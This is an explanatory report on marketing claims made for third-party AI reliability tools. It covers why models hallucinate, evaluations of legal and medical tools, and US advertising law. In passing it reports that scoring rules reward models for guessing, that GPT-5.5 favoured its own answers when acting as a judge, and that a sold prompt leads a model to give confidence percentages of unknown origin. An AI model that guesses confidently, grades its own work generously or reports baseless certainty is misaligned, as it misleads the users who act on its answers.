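# Marketing claims by third-party tools that promise more truthful AI, and how the law treats them

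## What are these tools, and what do their sellers promise?

A reliability tool is a product from someone other than an AI model's developer that promises to make the model's answers more accurate or trustworthy. The underlying model is the general-purpose model that the tool relies on, usually made by a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Some of these tools are a few paragraphs of stored instructions, while others are legal research services with large libraries of court decisions. Under advertising law in the United States and elsewhere, whether a promise of accuracy is lawful depends partly on the evidence the seller holds for it. How much a tool could improve accuracy depends on why the underlying models make things up.

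### Why language models produce false statements

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The model sees many examples of fluent writing, but no labels marking which statements are true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) starts its explanation from this gap. Large models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows regular patterns, but no pattern will reveal a stranger's birthday. A model that lacks the fact can still give a date in perfect English, and the date will probably be wrong. Such an output is usually called a hallucination, which OpenAI defines as a plausible but false statement. Other researchers, and some sellers, also use the word for a statement that its cited source does not support, even if the statement is true.

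Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper behind OpenAI's account, turned the birthday example into a theorem. They compared writing a valid sentence with the easier job of answering "is this sentence valid?" on a test set that is half valid sentences and half random errors. Any language model can do the easier job: count a sentence as valid if the model assigns it a probability above a fixed threshold. A model that does this badly must also write false sentences, at a rate of roughly

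(rate of errors in generated text) ≳ 2 × (rate of errors on the yes/no question).

The exact version subtracts two terms. One is the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The other measures how badly calibrated the model is, which the first stage of training tends to keep small. For facts without a pattern, the result gives a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

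Later training could teach the model to decline to answer when it is unsure, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that admits ignorance. OpenAI tested two of its 2025 models on a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model ranks higher if only right answers count, but the newer one is much better for anyone who acts on the answers, because it gives far fewer wrong ones.

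Whether hallucination can be eliminated depends on how it is defined as well as on engineering. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI responds to such claims by arguing that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Both can be right, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct answer, which would include a refusal, while OpenAI counts only confident wrong answers. A tool might therefore, in principle, stop a model from stating falsehoods by making it answer less often, but no tool can make it right about everything.

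The most common remedy is grounding, which ties the answer to specified documents. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a 2024 article on legal research tools, describes its two steps. A search system finds passages that resemble the user's question, and the underlying model then writes an answer using those passages. Either step can fail. The search may miss the right document or return one that looks relevant but no longer applies. For example, one legal tool in the Stanford tests presented the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions as current law after the Supreme Court had overruled it. The model may also accept a user's mistake. Another tool accepted the false premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the Court's same-sex marriage decision and gave reasons for her dissent.

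The Stanford researchers distinguished two failures that sellers tend to treat as one. An *incorrect* answer gets the law or the facts wrong, while a *misgrounded* answer states the law correctly but cites a source that does not support it. A hurried reader has little reason to suspect a misgrounded answer, because the cited decision exists and the link works.

### Four kinds of tool

**Prompt layers and browser plugins.** A prompt layer is a set of stored instructions sent to the model along with the user's request. PromptBase, an online marketplace for prompts, lists one called "Hallucination Detection Prevention" for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It is 752 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the seller says it "helps validate answers, ground them in sources, and prevent errors".

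In the seller's own sample run, the model answers a question about revenue growth at small software companies with figures sourced to "Benchmark reports (unnamed)" and similar. It then grades its own answer, reporting five hallucinations and giving the central figure, growth of 8–12% a month, a confidence of 72%. The "corrected" answer repeats that figure with 85% confidence, still without a named source. The run does end with a verdict that the answer is not fit for use. The prompt therefore produced some caution and many percentages of unknown origin, but no grounding that a reader could check.

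Some tools are free, too, such as the "Anti-Hallucination Protocol" that the website Mythos offers for users to paste into ChatGPT's settings. It tells the model to state only what it can verify and to label everything else with tags such as "[SPECULATION]" or "[UNVERIFIED]". Its author reports a "94% reduction in false factual claims" and "100% elimination of fake citations", but the only basis given is the phrase "In using this I have seen", with no count of questions and no comparison. Instructions like these add no facts and no means of verification. They may make a model hedge or decline more often, which could well be useful, since there is evidence that larger models have some usable signal of their own uncertainty. They can also make answers less accurate. One rule tells ChatGPT to answer questions about recent events with "I cannot access real-time information", which has often been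 untrue since ChatGPT gained web search in 2024.

Browser plugins belong in the same part of the market because individuals add them to a chatbot they already use, although most of them check finished answers. The Chrome Web Store listing for *Verol*, which the developer updated in June 2026, describes a plugin that picks out factual claims in a chatbot's reply, compares them with online sources and marks them red or green. The developer's pitch includes "Eliminate AI inaccuracy" and, for lawyers, "zero margin for error".

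There is little evidence on the size of this market. Verol's listing shows 22 users, and the Chrome Web Store shows 26 for *Hallucination detector for ChatGPT* and five for *Verity*, a plugin that "reveals the truth behind AI responses". Three small products are too few to estimate the market, and there is no count of people who copy prompts from web pages. Still, these figures do not suggest a mass market for such plugins, and some of the boldest claims come from sellers with very few users.

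**Grounding services** sell developers tools for building a chatbot on their own documents. Acurai announced one, accessed through a programming interface, as the "World's First 100% Accurate, Hallucination-Free, Chatbot Service". *100% Hallucination Elimination Using Acurai* (Wood and Forbes, 2024) describes Acurai's method as rewriting both the user's question and the retrieved passages before they reach the underlying model. The company's site still has the heading *100% Hallucination-Free AI*, though it is unclear whether the service is taking customers.

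A checker examines an answer after the model has written it. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) describes one called Automated Reasoning checks, which Amazon's cloud division sells and made generally available in August 2025. The customer uploads a document of rules, such as a bank's conditions for approving a mortgage. The software translates it into formal logic, with variables such as the credit score or down payment and rules that connect them. It then translates each AI answer into the same logic and returns one of three findings. "Valid" means that the answer follows the rules, "invalid" that it breaks them, and "satisfiable" that it could be true or false depending on unstated assumptions. The logical step is exact, but the translation from ordinary language is less certain, and customers set a confidence threshold for it. Amazon makes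 its own models, but the checker also works on answers from OpenAI's and Google's models, for which it is fully a third-party tool.

**Professional research products** combine other companies' models with a proprietary library and are sold to a particular profession. Law has the most developed examples. Lexis+ AI, from the legal publisher LexisNexis, uses several large language models and picks one to suit the task. *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* (Wellen, 2024) lists five checkpoints for every request. The system searches by words and by meaning, favours recent material, ranks cases with the help of Shepard's (LexisNexis's long-established service for tracking whether decisions are still good law), brings up the most authoritative courts, and confirms that the cases it cites exist. None of the five descriptions mentions checking whether a case supports the sentence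 it is attached to.

The distinction between third parties and model developers is becoming less clear. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic released more than 20 integrations for legal work in May 2026, including 12 plugins for particular legal roles. This report does not count an add-on as a reliability tool when the model's own developer sells it, though a law firm choosing between that add-on and a third-party tool may see little difference.

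### Four kinds of claim

Sellers' promises differ in strength, and the differences decide what evidence could support or refute them.

An *absolute* claim says that errors do not occur. Examples are Acurai's "100% accurate" and the "error-free AI solutions" that Alhena, a seller of customer-support chatbots, offers to online businesses. Taken literally, such a claim fails if the tool gives a single wrong answer, but in practice much depends on what the seller means by a hallucination. Acurai's evidence came from RAGTruth, a public dataset for testing whether answers stick to the documents supplied with the question. An answer can match those documents perfectly and still be false if they are wrong or out of date. The title of the December 2024 version of Acurai's paper claimed elimination without limits. The company's researchers narrowed the title in March 2025 to *100% Elimination of Hallucinations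 on RAGTruth for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo*, which named one dataset and two underlying models that were already old.

*Numerical* claims give a rate. A directory run by the Australian government lists *Superficial*, a checker, with "99.5% one-shot factual accuracy across major models" and the claim that "It eliminates hallucinations". An accuracy of 99.5% leaves one error in 200, which the customer can apparently eliminate by adding "configurable workflows". A rate is more informative when the seller also gives its basis. AI Seer advertises a score of 98% for its citation checker, Facticity, and states that this was 88 correct classifications out of 90. These figures show that the test was small and that one or two more mistakes would have changed the advertised score.

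In a *comparative* claim, the seller says that its tool does better than something else. Ambrogi (2026), in *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite*, reported that the legal software company Filevine had launched a citator, a service that tells lawyers whether a decision still stands, and a tool for checking briefs. Its chief executive said that they perform at least as well as the leading citators from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Advertisers commonly make a vaguer claim, that their tools make fewer errors than "general-purpose" chatbots. That comparison quickly becomes outdated because general-purpose models keep improving, and the seller may not disclose which model it tested or when.

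*Process* claims describe how the product works and leave the buyer to infer how accurate the results are. LexisNexis has told lawyers that Lexis+ AI bases every answer on the company's own legal library, which it calls the largest "accurate and exclusive" collection in the world. Such a statement can be literally true even when an answer is wrong, because retrieval can fail. Of the four kinds of claim, this one appears to promise the least and is probably the hardest to refute.

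### How legal-research sellers changed their wording

Legal research is the only part of this market with a usable record of what sellers said and when. That record begins in October 2023, when LexisNexis opened Lexis+ AI to all its US customers and promised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations (LawSites, 2023). Competitors made similar statements that year. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford study of these products, compared statements by LexisNexis, Casetext and Thomson Reuters and noted that none of the three had given clear evidence for them. It also found that, in tests, the tools still made errors, though fewer than a general-purpose model.

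Damien Charlotin, who keeps a public database of court cases involving AI-invented material, checked archived copies of the sellers' web pages to see whether their promises had changed. He published the results on LLRX in 2026 as *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*. He expected to find that sellers had promised hallucination-free products, then backed away from that claim when evidence contradicted it.

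LexisNexis comes closest to that pattern. In spring 2024, Serena Wellen, a vice president at the company, published a post with "Hallucination-Free" in its title. The title now says "Trustworthy" instead, but the web address still contains the old phrase. Wellen originally wrote that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". In the edited US version, which is still dated 3 May 2024, the same sentence describes the citations as "verified and reliable". The British version promises only that "all results have linked legal citations", which would be true even if every link led to an irrelevant case. It also quotes the company's launch slogan without the words "hallucination-free". Charlotin found the original wording still online for the Australian market, where a LexisNexis (2024) press release had made the same promise in June 2024.

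Even the first version made a narrower claim than its headline. The company limited the promise to citations with links, told users to review any citation without one, and conceded that no generative AI tool could deliver 100% accuracy. A careful reader could have worked out that the company was promising little more than that the cited documents existed. But one litigant quoted the post as an assurance of accuracy, and a court later fined that litigant over a filing. By May 2025 the company was writing that its assistant, Protégé, "Reduces Hallucination Risk", and in August it told users that every linked citation "must be thoroughly vetted and verified before use".

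Casetext had gone further than LexisNexis, saying that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts" because it answered only from reliable sources or not at all. Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext in August 2023, was already more guarded. It wrote that "we avoid" hallucinations in its Westlaw product by relying on trusted content, but in the same piece advised lawyers to check the sources and treat the results as a starting point. In later marketing for CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters writes of reducing or minimising hallucinations and asks users to verify everything.

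Until mid-2024, the publisher vLex told visitors that its Vincent AI drew on its own library "to ensure only real cases and materials are referenced", under a heading about safeguarding against hallucination. It then adopted the motto "trust but verify". A February 2025 announcement still contrasted Vincent with "general-purpose AI tools prone to hallucination". This replaced the absolute claim with a comparative one, alongside a claim about the use of verified sources.

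In mid-2025, the landing page of UnlikelyAI, a London start-up, opened with the phrase "hallucination-free". The phrase later disappeared, and a profile in The Innovator's *Startup Of The Week* gives the company's figure for an insurance customer as "99%+ accuracy on definitive answers". If the system can decline to give a definitive answer, that rate covers only the cases where it gave one, and a buyer needs to know how many cases it left undecided to interpret the 99%. OpenAI's two models are an example of why this matters, since they had nearly the same share of right answers but very different shares of wrong ones.

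Other sellers had little to retract. Charlotin found almost no sign that Harvey, one of the earliest legal AI companies, ever promised hallucination-free output, and he credits it with publishing its own hallucination rate. In *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024), Harvey does claim that its models "significantly outperform publicly available LLMs" on a test it designed itself, but it acknowledges in the same sentence that all models show "substantial room for improvement". Charlotin found nothing to criticise about Legora, another start-up, but few archived pages survive, so this is weak evidence that the company was careful.

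The main sellers, Charlotin wrote, "were a bit more cautious than I had first thought", though most still overclaimed and later backed away, at least implicitly. He counted as many overclaimers and ambiguous hedgers as careful operators. He noted that his method covered only written marketing on the web, and that sales staff may have been bolder in person. He opened with a lawyer who said that training sessions for Eve, a drafting tool, had included assurances about safeguards against hallucinations, while Eve's website was already using the "trust but verify" line.

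The reason the wording softened is harder to establish. Charlotin uses the Stanford study as a dividing line, reasoning that before it a marketing team could in good faith believe engineers who said retrieval had solved the problem. The dates fit that explanation, but courts were also punishing lawyers for invented citations in these years, and no seller seems to have explained its edits. Charlotin also warns against quoting the study's error rates as if they described the tools of 2026, which are much better.

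A similar change has happened faster outside law. In January 2026, the Chrome Web Store listing for *pinock.io*, a ChatGPT plugin, advertised "AI Hallucination Proof" and a "Truth Layer". By September, its developer had rewritten the listing to call the product "a verification assistant, not a guarantee that an answer is correct". In June of the same year, Verol promised to eliminate inaccuracy. Individual sellers have become more careful, but newcomers still make the claims that LexisNexis and Casetext made in 2023.

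## How much do these tools reduce errors?

Some reliability tools make fewer errors than a general-purpose model, but how many fewer depends on how the tool works, what people ask it and when the test took place. The best-known figures come from spring 2024 tests in the Stanford study of legal research tools. Later tests show a much smaller advantage in law and contradictory results in medicine.

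### Where each mechanism can fail

A prompt layer adds no facts, so it can reduce errors mainly by making the model hedge or decline when its answer would probably have been wrong. This works only if the model follows the instructions and its uncertainty reliably predicts its errors. If its uncertainty predicts them poorly, the model will withhold right answers about as often as wrong ones.

Models do not reliably follow instructions. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* that even the leading models still commit common violations, such as leaving out required elements or misreading the instruction. Developers usually check compliance by asking another model, which the researchers found unreliable for complex instructions. Their own verifier did significantly better on a benchmark of 820 examples. It splits an instruction into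 separate requirements, tests the mechanical ones with code and leaves only matters such as tone to a language model. Compliance with anti-hallucination prompts would be hard to check even with this method, because code can confirm that an answer contains the tag "[UNVERIFIED]" but not that the tag is on the right sentences.

A fair test of a "be accurate" instruction would compare the same model's answers to the same questions with and without it, counting right, wrong and declined answers separately. Neither the PromptBase seller nor the Mythos protocol's author reports such a comparison, and the independent evaluations of legal and medical tools did not include one. It is therefore unknown how much these prompts help, though some benefit is plausible.

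Grounding does add knowledge, but in law a passage that resembles the question can easily be the wrong one. The Stanford researchers asked Lexis+ AI to define the "moral wrong doctrine", a criminal-law rule about mistakes of fact, and it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated concept. They also gave Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, a bar-exam question about whether a court should dismiss a wrongful-death suit after a plane crash. The question was about negligence, but the tool retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. To find the right documents, it would first have had to identify the legal issue, which is a good part of a lawyer's job.

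The model can misread a passage even when the tool finds the right one. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, another Thomson Reuters product, attributed a policy to a court when the court was only describing the defendant's policy. Lexis+ AI presented a rule as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it. Westlaw also reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which a state court cannot do.

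The mix of these failures differed by product. *Hallucination-Free?* reports that poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% for Lexis+ AI and 61% for Westlaw. (An answer could have several causes.) Better retrieval might therefore have helped Lexis+ AI a good deal, while in most of Westlaw's errors the model had relevant text but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

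One of Westlaw's safeguards may have hidden errors. The researchers saw Westlaw's tool state propositions from overruled cases without citing the cases. They suspected that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Thomson Reuters's citator had red-flagged. If so, users had no link to check for the statements most likely to be false.

*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tested models on clinical guidelines that had changed. The models received only the clinical topic in one condition, the topic and the old recommendation in a second, and also the evidence behind the new recommendation in a third. The third condition tests reading separately from search, because the models were given the relevant evidence. The paper bases its main analyses on that condition and still reports systematic failures.

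A second language model, used as a checker, helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the model it checks. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong and the checker catches 80% of errors, whatever their cause, two wrong answers remain. If the checker would have made five of those ten mistakes itself and misses all five, but catches four of the others, six wrong answers remain. Some overlap is likely, since models learn from much of the same text and a third-party checker may use the same underlying model as the product it checks.

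*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how well AI models judge answers. Physicians compared pairs of answers from four AI systems, and three of the underlying models then judged the same pairs. The researchers measured how closely each model's ranking of the systems matched the physicians', from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.47, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.27 and GPT-5.5 scored −0.20, partly because GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy. A panel combining several models scored −0.07, so adding judges did not cancel out their errors. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, however. Ranking four systems also differs from finding a false sentence in one answer, and a checking tool that can look up a source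 has more information to work with.

Formal-logic checkers, such as Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, use a solver to reach a verdict. A solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The weak point of these checkers is the translation into logic. For example, a bank might require a credit score above 650, but the software might encode this as "below 650". Checking whether any applicant could qualify would not reveal the error, because the result is yes under either version. The solver would then correctly apply the wrong rule and reject an applicant with a score of 700.

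Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Amazon's cloud division, studied this kind of error in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*. They call a translation equivalent to a correct reference version if neither can be true while the other is false. The dangerous translations fail this test but produce the same verdict as the reference. A method that uses only the verdict can do no better than chance at separating them from sound translations, because both produce the same verdict.

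Their benchmark had 950 machine-written translations of 197 problems, and 260 of the translations had this hidden fault. That share reflects how the researchers assembled the benchmark and is not an error rate for Amazon's product. They also trained a detector. Given a random sound translation and a random faulty one, it scores the sound one higher about 96% of the time. But the detector is itself a language model, so a customer who relies on it gets only a probability that a translation is sound.

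The rules must also be complete and up to date. If the bank's document does not cover self-employed applicants, the solver has no rule for catching a wrong answer about them. If the document is a year old and the policy has since changed, "valid" means the answer agrees with last year's policy.

### The Stanford study

Magesh, Surani and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered the list publicly before testing, so that they could not select questions based on the tools' answers. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar-exam preparation; 70 concerned recent changes in the law or differences between courts; 22 contained a false premise; and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. Between March and May 2024 they put every question to Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. For comparison, they also asked GPT-4,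 then a leading general-purpose model, which had no documents to consult. They graded the answers by hand. Another grader, using only the written criteria, marked a sample of 48 and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

The study counts an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and a single false statement is enough. It counts refusals as incomplete, along with correct answers that lack citations for their key points. An answer counts as accurate only if it is both correct and properly sourced.

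| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% |

The GPT-4 figures come from *Trust But Verify*, a guide to AI research for lawyers. The row for Ask Practical Law AI does not add up to 100%, and published versions of its figures differ by about one percentage point.

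The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of all questions, well below GPT-4's rate, but much of that reduction came from answering less often. Only Lexis+ AI was clearly more reliable than GPT-4 when it answered. With incomplete answers left out, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% to 47% for Westlaw, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4. The researchers also found that the answers Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

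Westlaw's poor result is partly due to the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. A longer answer has more chances to contain a false statement. If errors occurred at random at Lexis+ AI's rate per word, an answer of Westlaw's length would contain at least one about 26% of the time. By this rough estimate, length accounts for a little over half of the gap between Lexis+ AI's 17% and Westlaw's 33%. The lawyer still has to find the error, and a longer answer takes more time to check.

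The comparison with GPT-4 also somewhat favored the tools. The researchers told GPT-4, "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary", because they wanted definite answers with citations, like those the legal products give. GPT-4 left very few questions unanswered. A cautious instruction, like those in a prompt layer, might have lowered its hallucination rate and raised its share of incomplete answers. The study measured each product as a whole, so it cannot separate the effect of the legal library from that of the instructions.

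The tools were most accurate on questions with false premises, even though these are a well-known weakness of chatbots. Agreement with a user's mistake contributed to at most 6% of any tool's hallucinated answers, so the invented Ginsburg dissent was not a typical error.

### What the companies disputed

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The only Thomson Reuters tool it covered was Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a collection of how-to guides and checklists, and it compared this with LexisNexis's general research tool. LawSites reported that critics called the comparison unfair. Greg Lambert, who manages research services at the law firm Jackson Walker, asked the Westlaw tool the Ginsburg question and got the right answer. The researchers replied that they had asked Thomson Reuters for access three times without success.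 The company then gave them access, and the new results were worse for Thomson Reuters. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that Westlaw's hallucination rate was nearly twice that of Lexis+ AI.

Jeff Pfeifer, chief product officer of LexisNexis, objected on other grounds, telling Legal Dive that the researchers had never contacted the company and that its own analysis suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination". He stood by the promise of hallucination-free linked citations and added that a new version released in late April had addressed many of the problems.

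The argument about links is mostly about definitions. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it named a real case with a working citation. The citation meets LexisNexis's standard, but the answer is useless. Pfeifer's point about the new version is stronger, because the researchers wrote that their results did not cover it. Meanwhile, LexisNexis (2024) quoted the study's comparisons in its promotion, including 65% accuracy for its product against 18% for Ask Practical Law AI.

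In a response that Practice Source republished, Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, said that internal tests showed about 90% accuracy, compared with the 42% that Stanford found. The company had used hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a more senior one settling disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford questions included types that customers rarely or never ask.

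He may well be right about the questions. The Stanford researchers made theirs hard on purpose and wrote that the results do not estimate the error rate in everyday use. They were testing the sellers' claim that retrieval had solved the problem, and hard questions can settle that. But a gap of 48 percentage points is large, and because Thomson Reuters did not publish its questions or grades, outsiders cannot tell how much of it comes from easier questions and how much from more lenient marking. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes a legal blog that makes the same complaint about both companies.

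The figures are now out of date, as Charlotin warned. He adds on LLRX that the study was already behind the technology when it came out, but he is just as critical of anyone who says that retrieval or any other technique has ended hallucination.

*U.S. v. Farris*, a federal appeals court decision from April 2026, supports him on the second point. A lawyer had filed a brief prepared with CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters's newer assistant, apparently after August 2025. It cited real cases but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. One brief can't show how often this happens, and the lawyer had left the checking to his staff. But it does show that a kind of error the Stanford researchers called harder to spot than an invented case was still reaching court.

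### Later tests of legal tools

The fullest later comparison is *VLAIR* (2025), by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Law firms supplied 200 questions typical of private practice, with model answers, and Vals discarded one because of a mistake in its wording. In July 2025 the company put the questions to three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT with web search. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. At least two people graded each answer.

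When the products gave an answer, the legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. ChatGPT was more accurate than the average legal tool on five of the ten types of question and level on one. The legal tools averaged six points more than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid authority, although ChatGPT did better on questions that needed the latest information, which it could find on the open web. A group of lawyers working without generative AI scored 69% overall, against 74% to 78% for the AI products. Vals thought the lawyers lost marks partly because they wrote shorter answers.

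A law firm could reasonably pay for those six points, since lawyers have to cite authority. But this is a much smaller advantage than "hallucination-free" suggested, and Vals expected it to shrink as general products gained tools for longer research. Most of the systems did worse on questions about more than one state's law, scoring 14 points lower on average. ChatGPT's score did not fall, though there were only 14 such questions.

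The test also has gaps. Sellers took part voluntarily and could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant is a Vals customer. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part but then did not want its results made public. Sellers have little reason to withdraw good scores, so the published results probably overstate how well legal tools perform as a group. They do not directly measure the tools sold by LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters.

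The Vals accuracy scores also cannot be compared directly with the Stanford percentages. Vals graded correctness and sources separately and could give partial credit, whereas the Stanford study counted an answer as a hallucination if it had even one unsupported citation.

### Contradictory results in medicine

In a larger and more recent test in medicine, the specialised product won. Feng and colleagues compared OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions for doctors, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all three with web search on. In June 2026, 149 practising US physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties without knowing which system had written each one. The main set was 620 questions that doctors had recently asked OpenEvidence.

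Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 points, Claude and Gemini were both close to −2, and GPT-5.5 scored −21. Against GPT-5.5 alone, the physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate in 45% of comparisons and less accurate in 15%, and saw no difference in the rest. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, ease of verification and quality of sources.

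These figures measure preferences, not error rates. An answer can win a comparison because the other is worse, and two equally wrong answers tie. The physicians spent a median of about two minutes on each comparison, too little time to check sources thoroughly. In the main analysis they did not see the citations, yet OpenEvidence's biggest lead was on source quality. It also led among physicians who did see them. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons.

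OpenEvidence supplied the questions for the study, emailed 12,000 physicians and ran the survey, which about 1% of them completed. The researchers had no affiliation with the company, fixed their analysis in advance and published the data. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among physicians who did not have an account with it. The lead was also smaller, at 14 points on accuracy, on questions from HealthBench, a public test set from OpenAI. Because it remained in both cases, it is hard to attribute the whole result to physicians' existing ties to OpenEvidence or to the company's choice of questions.

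According to Feng and colleagues, another study found the opposite, that general-purpose tools did better than specialised ones, including OpenEvidence, on several clinical measures. Its questions came from one organisation's ChatGPT account, and 12 physicians from a single institution scored each answer separately. In both studies, doctors had originally put the questions to the kind of tool that did better. Doctors may ask the two kinds of product different things, and each may be better at what its own users want. The wider debate is also unresolved. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites both a paper reporting that general models outperform clinical tools on medical benchmarks and an objection that these benchmarks are too limited to support such a broad conclusion.

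### Does the benefit shrink as models improve?

Legal AI tools' advantage over general chatbots has probably shrunk. In the 2024 tests, Lexis+ AI gave accurate, properly sourced answers 16 percentage points more often than GPT-4. By July 2025, the legal tools in the Vals test were level with ChatGPT on correctness and six points ahead on sources. The two tests covered different products and asked different questions, so they do not establish a trend. The likely reason for the change is that GPT-4 had answered from its training data, whereas ChatGPT could search the web, which gave it a version of the feature the legal tools were selling.

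A checker removes fewer errors as the underlying model improves, even if it still catches the same share of them. One that catches half of all errors removes 20 per 100 answers when the model gets 40 wrong, but only two when the model gets four wrong. False alarms do not fall in the same way. If the checker wrongly flags 5% of correct answers, then with the better model it raises about five false alarms for every two errors it catches, and users may start to ignore it.

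Prompt layers seem most likely to lose their value as models improve, since developers can train the model itself to admit uncertainty. General web retrieval may lose value too, now that chatbots search the web themselves. Access to private or licensed documents should stay useful longer, because even a better model cannot read a publisher's closed library or a bank's internal rules unless someone supplies them. A logic checker may also keep some value where a customer needs the same rule applied the same way thousands of times, provided someone has checked the translation of that rule into formal logic.

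The medical results fit this picture only in part. In June 2026, OpenEvidence still led strong general models that could search the web, so specialised engineering can still make a difference that doctors notice. However, Feng and colleagues did little to tailor the general models' prompts, and they suggest that better prompts might have improved those models' results. Newer general models have come out since.

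An added layer can even keep a customer on an older model. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, published in September 2026, describes tests of Doctorina, a medical product that combines several AI agents. The version tested used OpenAI's o3 to question patients and an August 2025 version of GPT-5 to write the final recommendations. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 when Feng and colleagues ran their tests in June. A seller may have good reasons for keeping an older model, since every change means testing the whole product again. But the buyer gains the benefit of the layer and loses whatever the newer model would have added, and only a test against the current model would show which is larger.

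## What must a US seller be able to prove before it advertises?

In the United States, it is unlawful for a seller to publish a factual claim without already having evidence for it, even if the claim later turns out to be true. This rule comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against sellers of AI tools, as it does against sellers of fruit juice and replacement windows.

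Suppose a small company charges $10 a month for a prompt layer that works with another company's chatbot. On its web page, the company claims in large type that the product "cuts hallucinations by 80%", is "the most trustworthy AI" and is "independently verified". Small grey text at the bottom reads "Results may vary. AI can make mistakes."

### When is a claim deceptive?

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress known as the Deception Statement. An advertisement is deceptive if a representation or omission in it is material and is likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances. A representation or omission is material if it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC does not have to show that the advertisement actually misled anyone.

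A claim can be express or implied. The express claim in the example is the 80% cut. A reader would probably also infer that the seller compared the same model with and without the prompt, that customers get that model today, and that the test questions resembled the reader's own. The seller is responsible for these implied claims too, if they are reasonable readings. The FTC judges the advertisement as a whole, so the placement of phrases matters. Listerine's label once put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" just before a line about colds and sore throats, and the FTC concluded that together they presented the mouthwash as a remedy for colds. Similarly, "independently verified" beside "80%" suggests that an outsider confirmed the number.

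A true figure can mislead if the seller leaves out important facts. Suppose that a model alone gets 75 of 100 test questions right and 20 wrong, and declines five. With the seller's prompt, it gets 46 right and four wrong, and declines 50. The prompt cuts wrong answers by 80%, but the buyer also loses 29 right answers. A seller must disclose whatever is needed to keep the advertisement from misleading buyers, but not everything they might want to know. Someone who reads "cuts hallucinations by 80%" could reasonably expect to keep most of the right answers, so failing to mention the extra refusals is probably deceptive.

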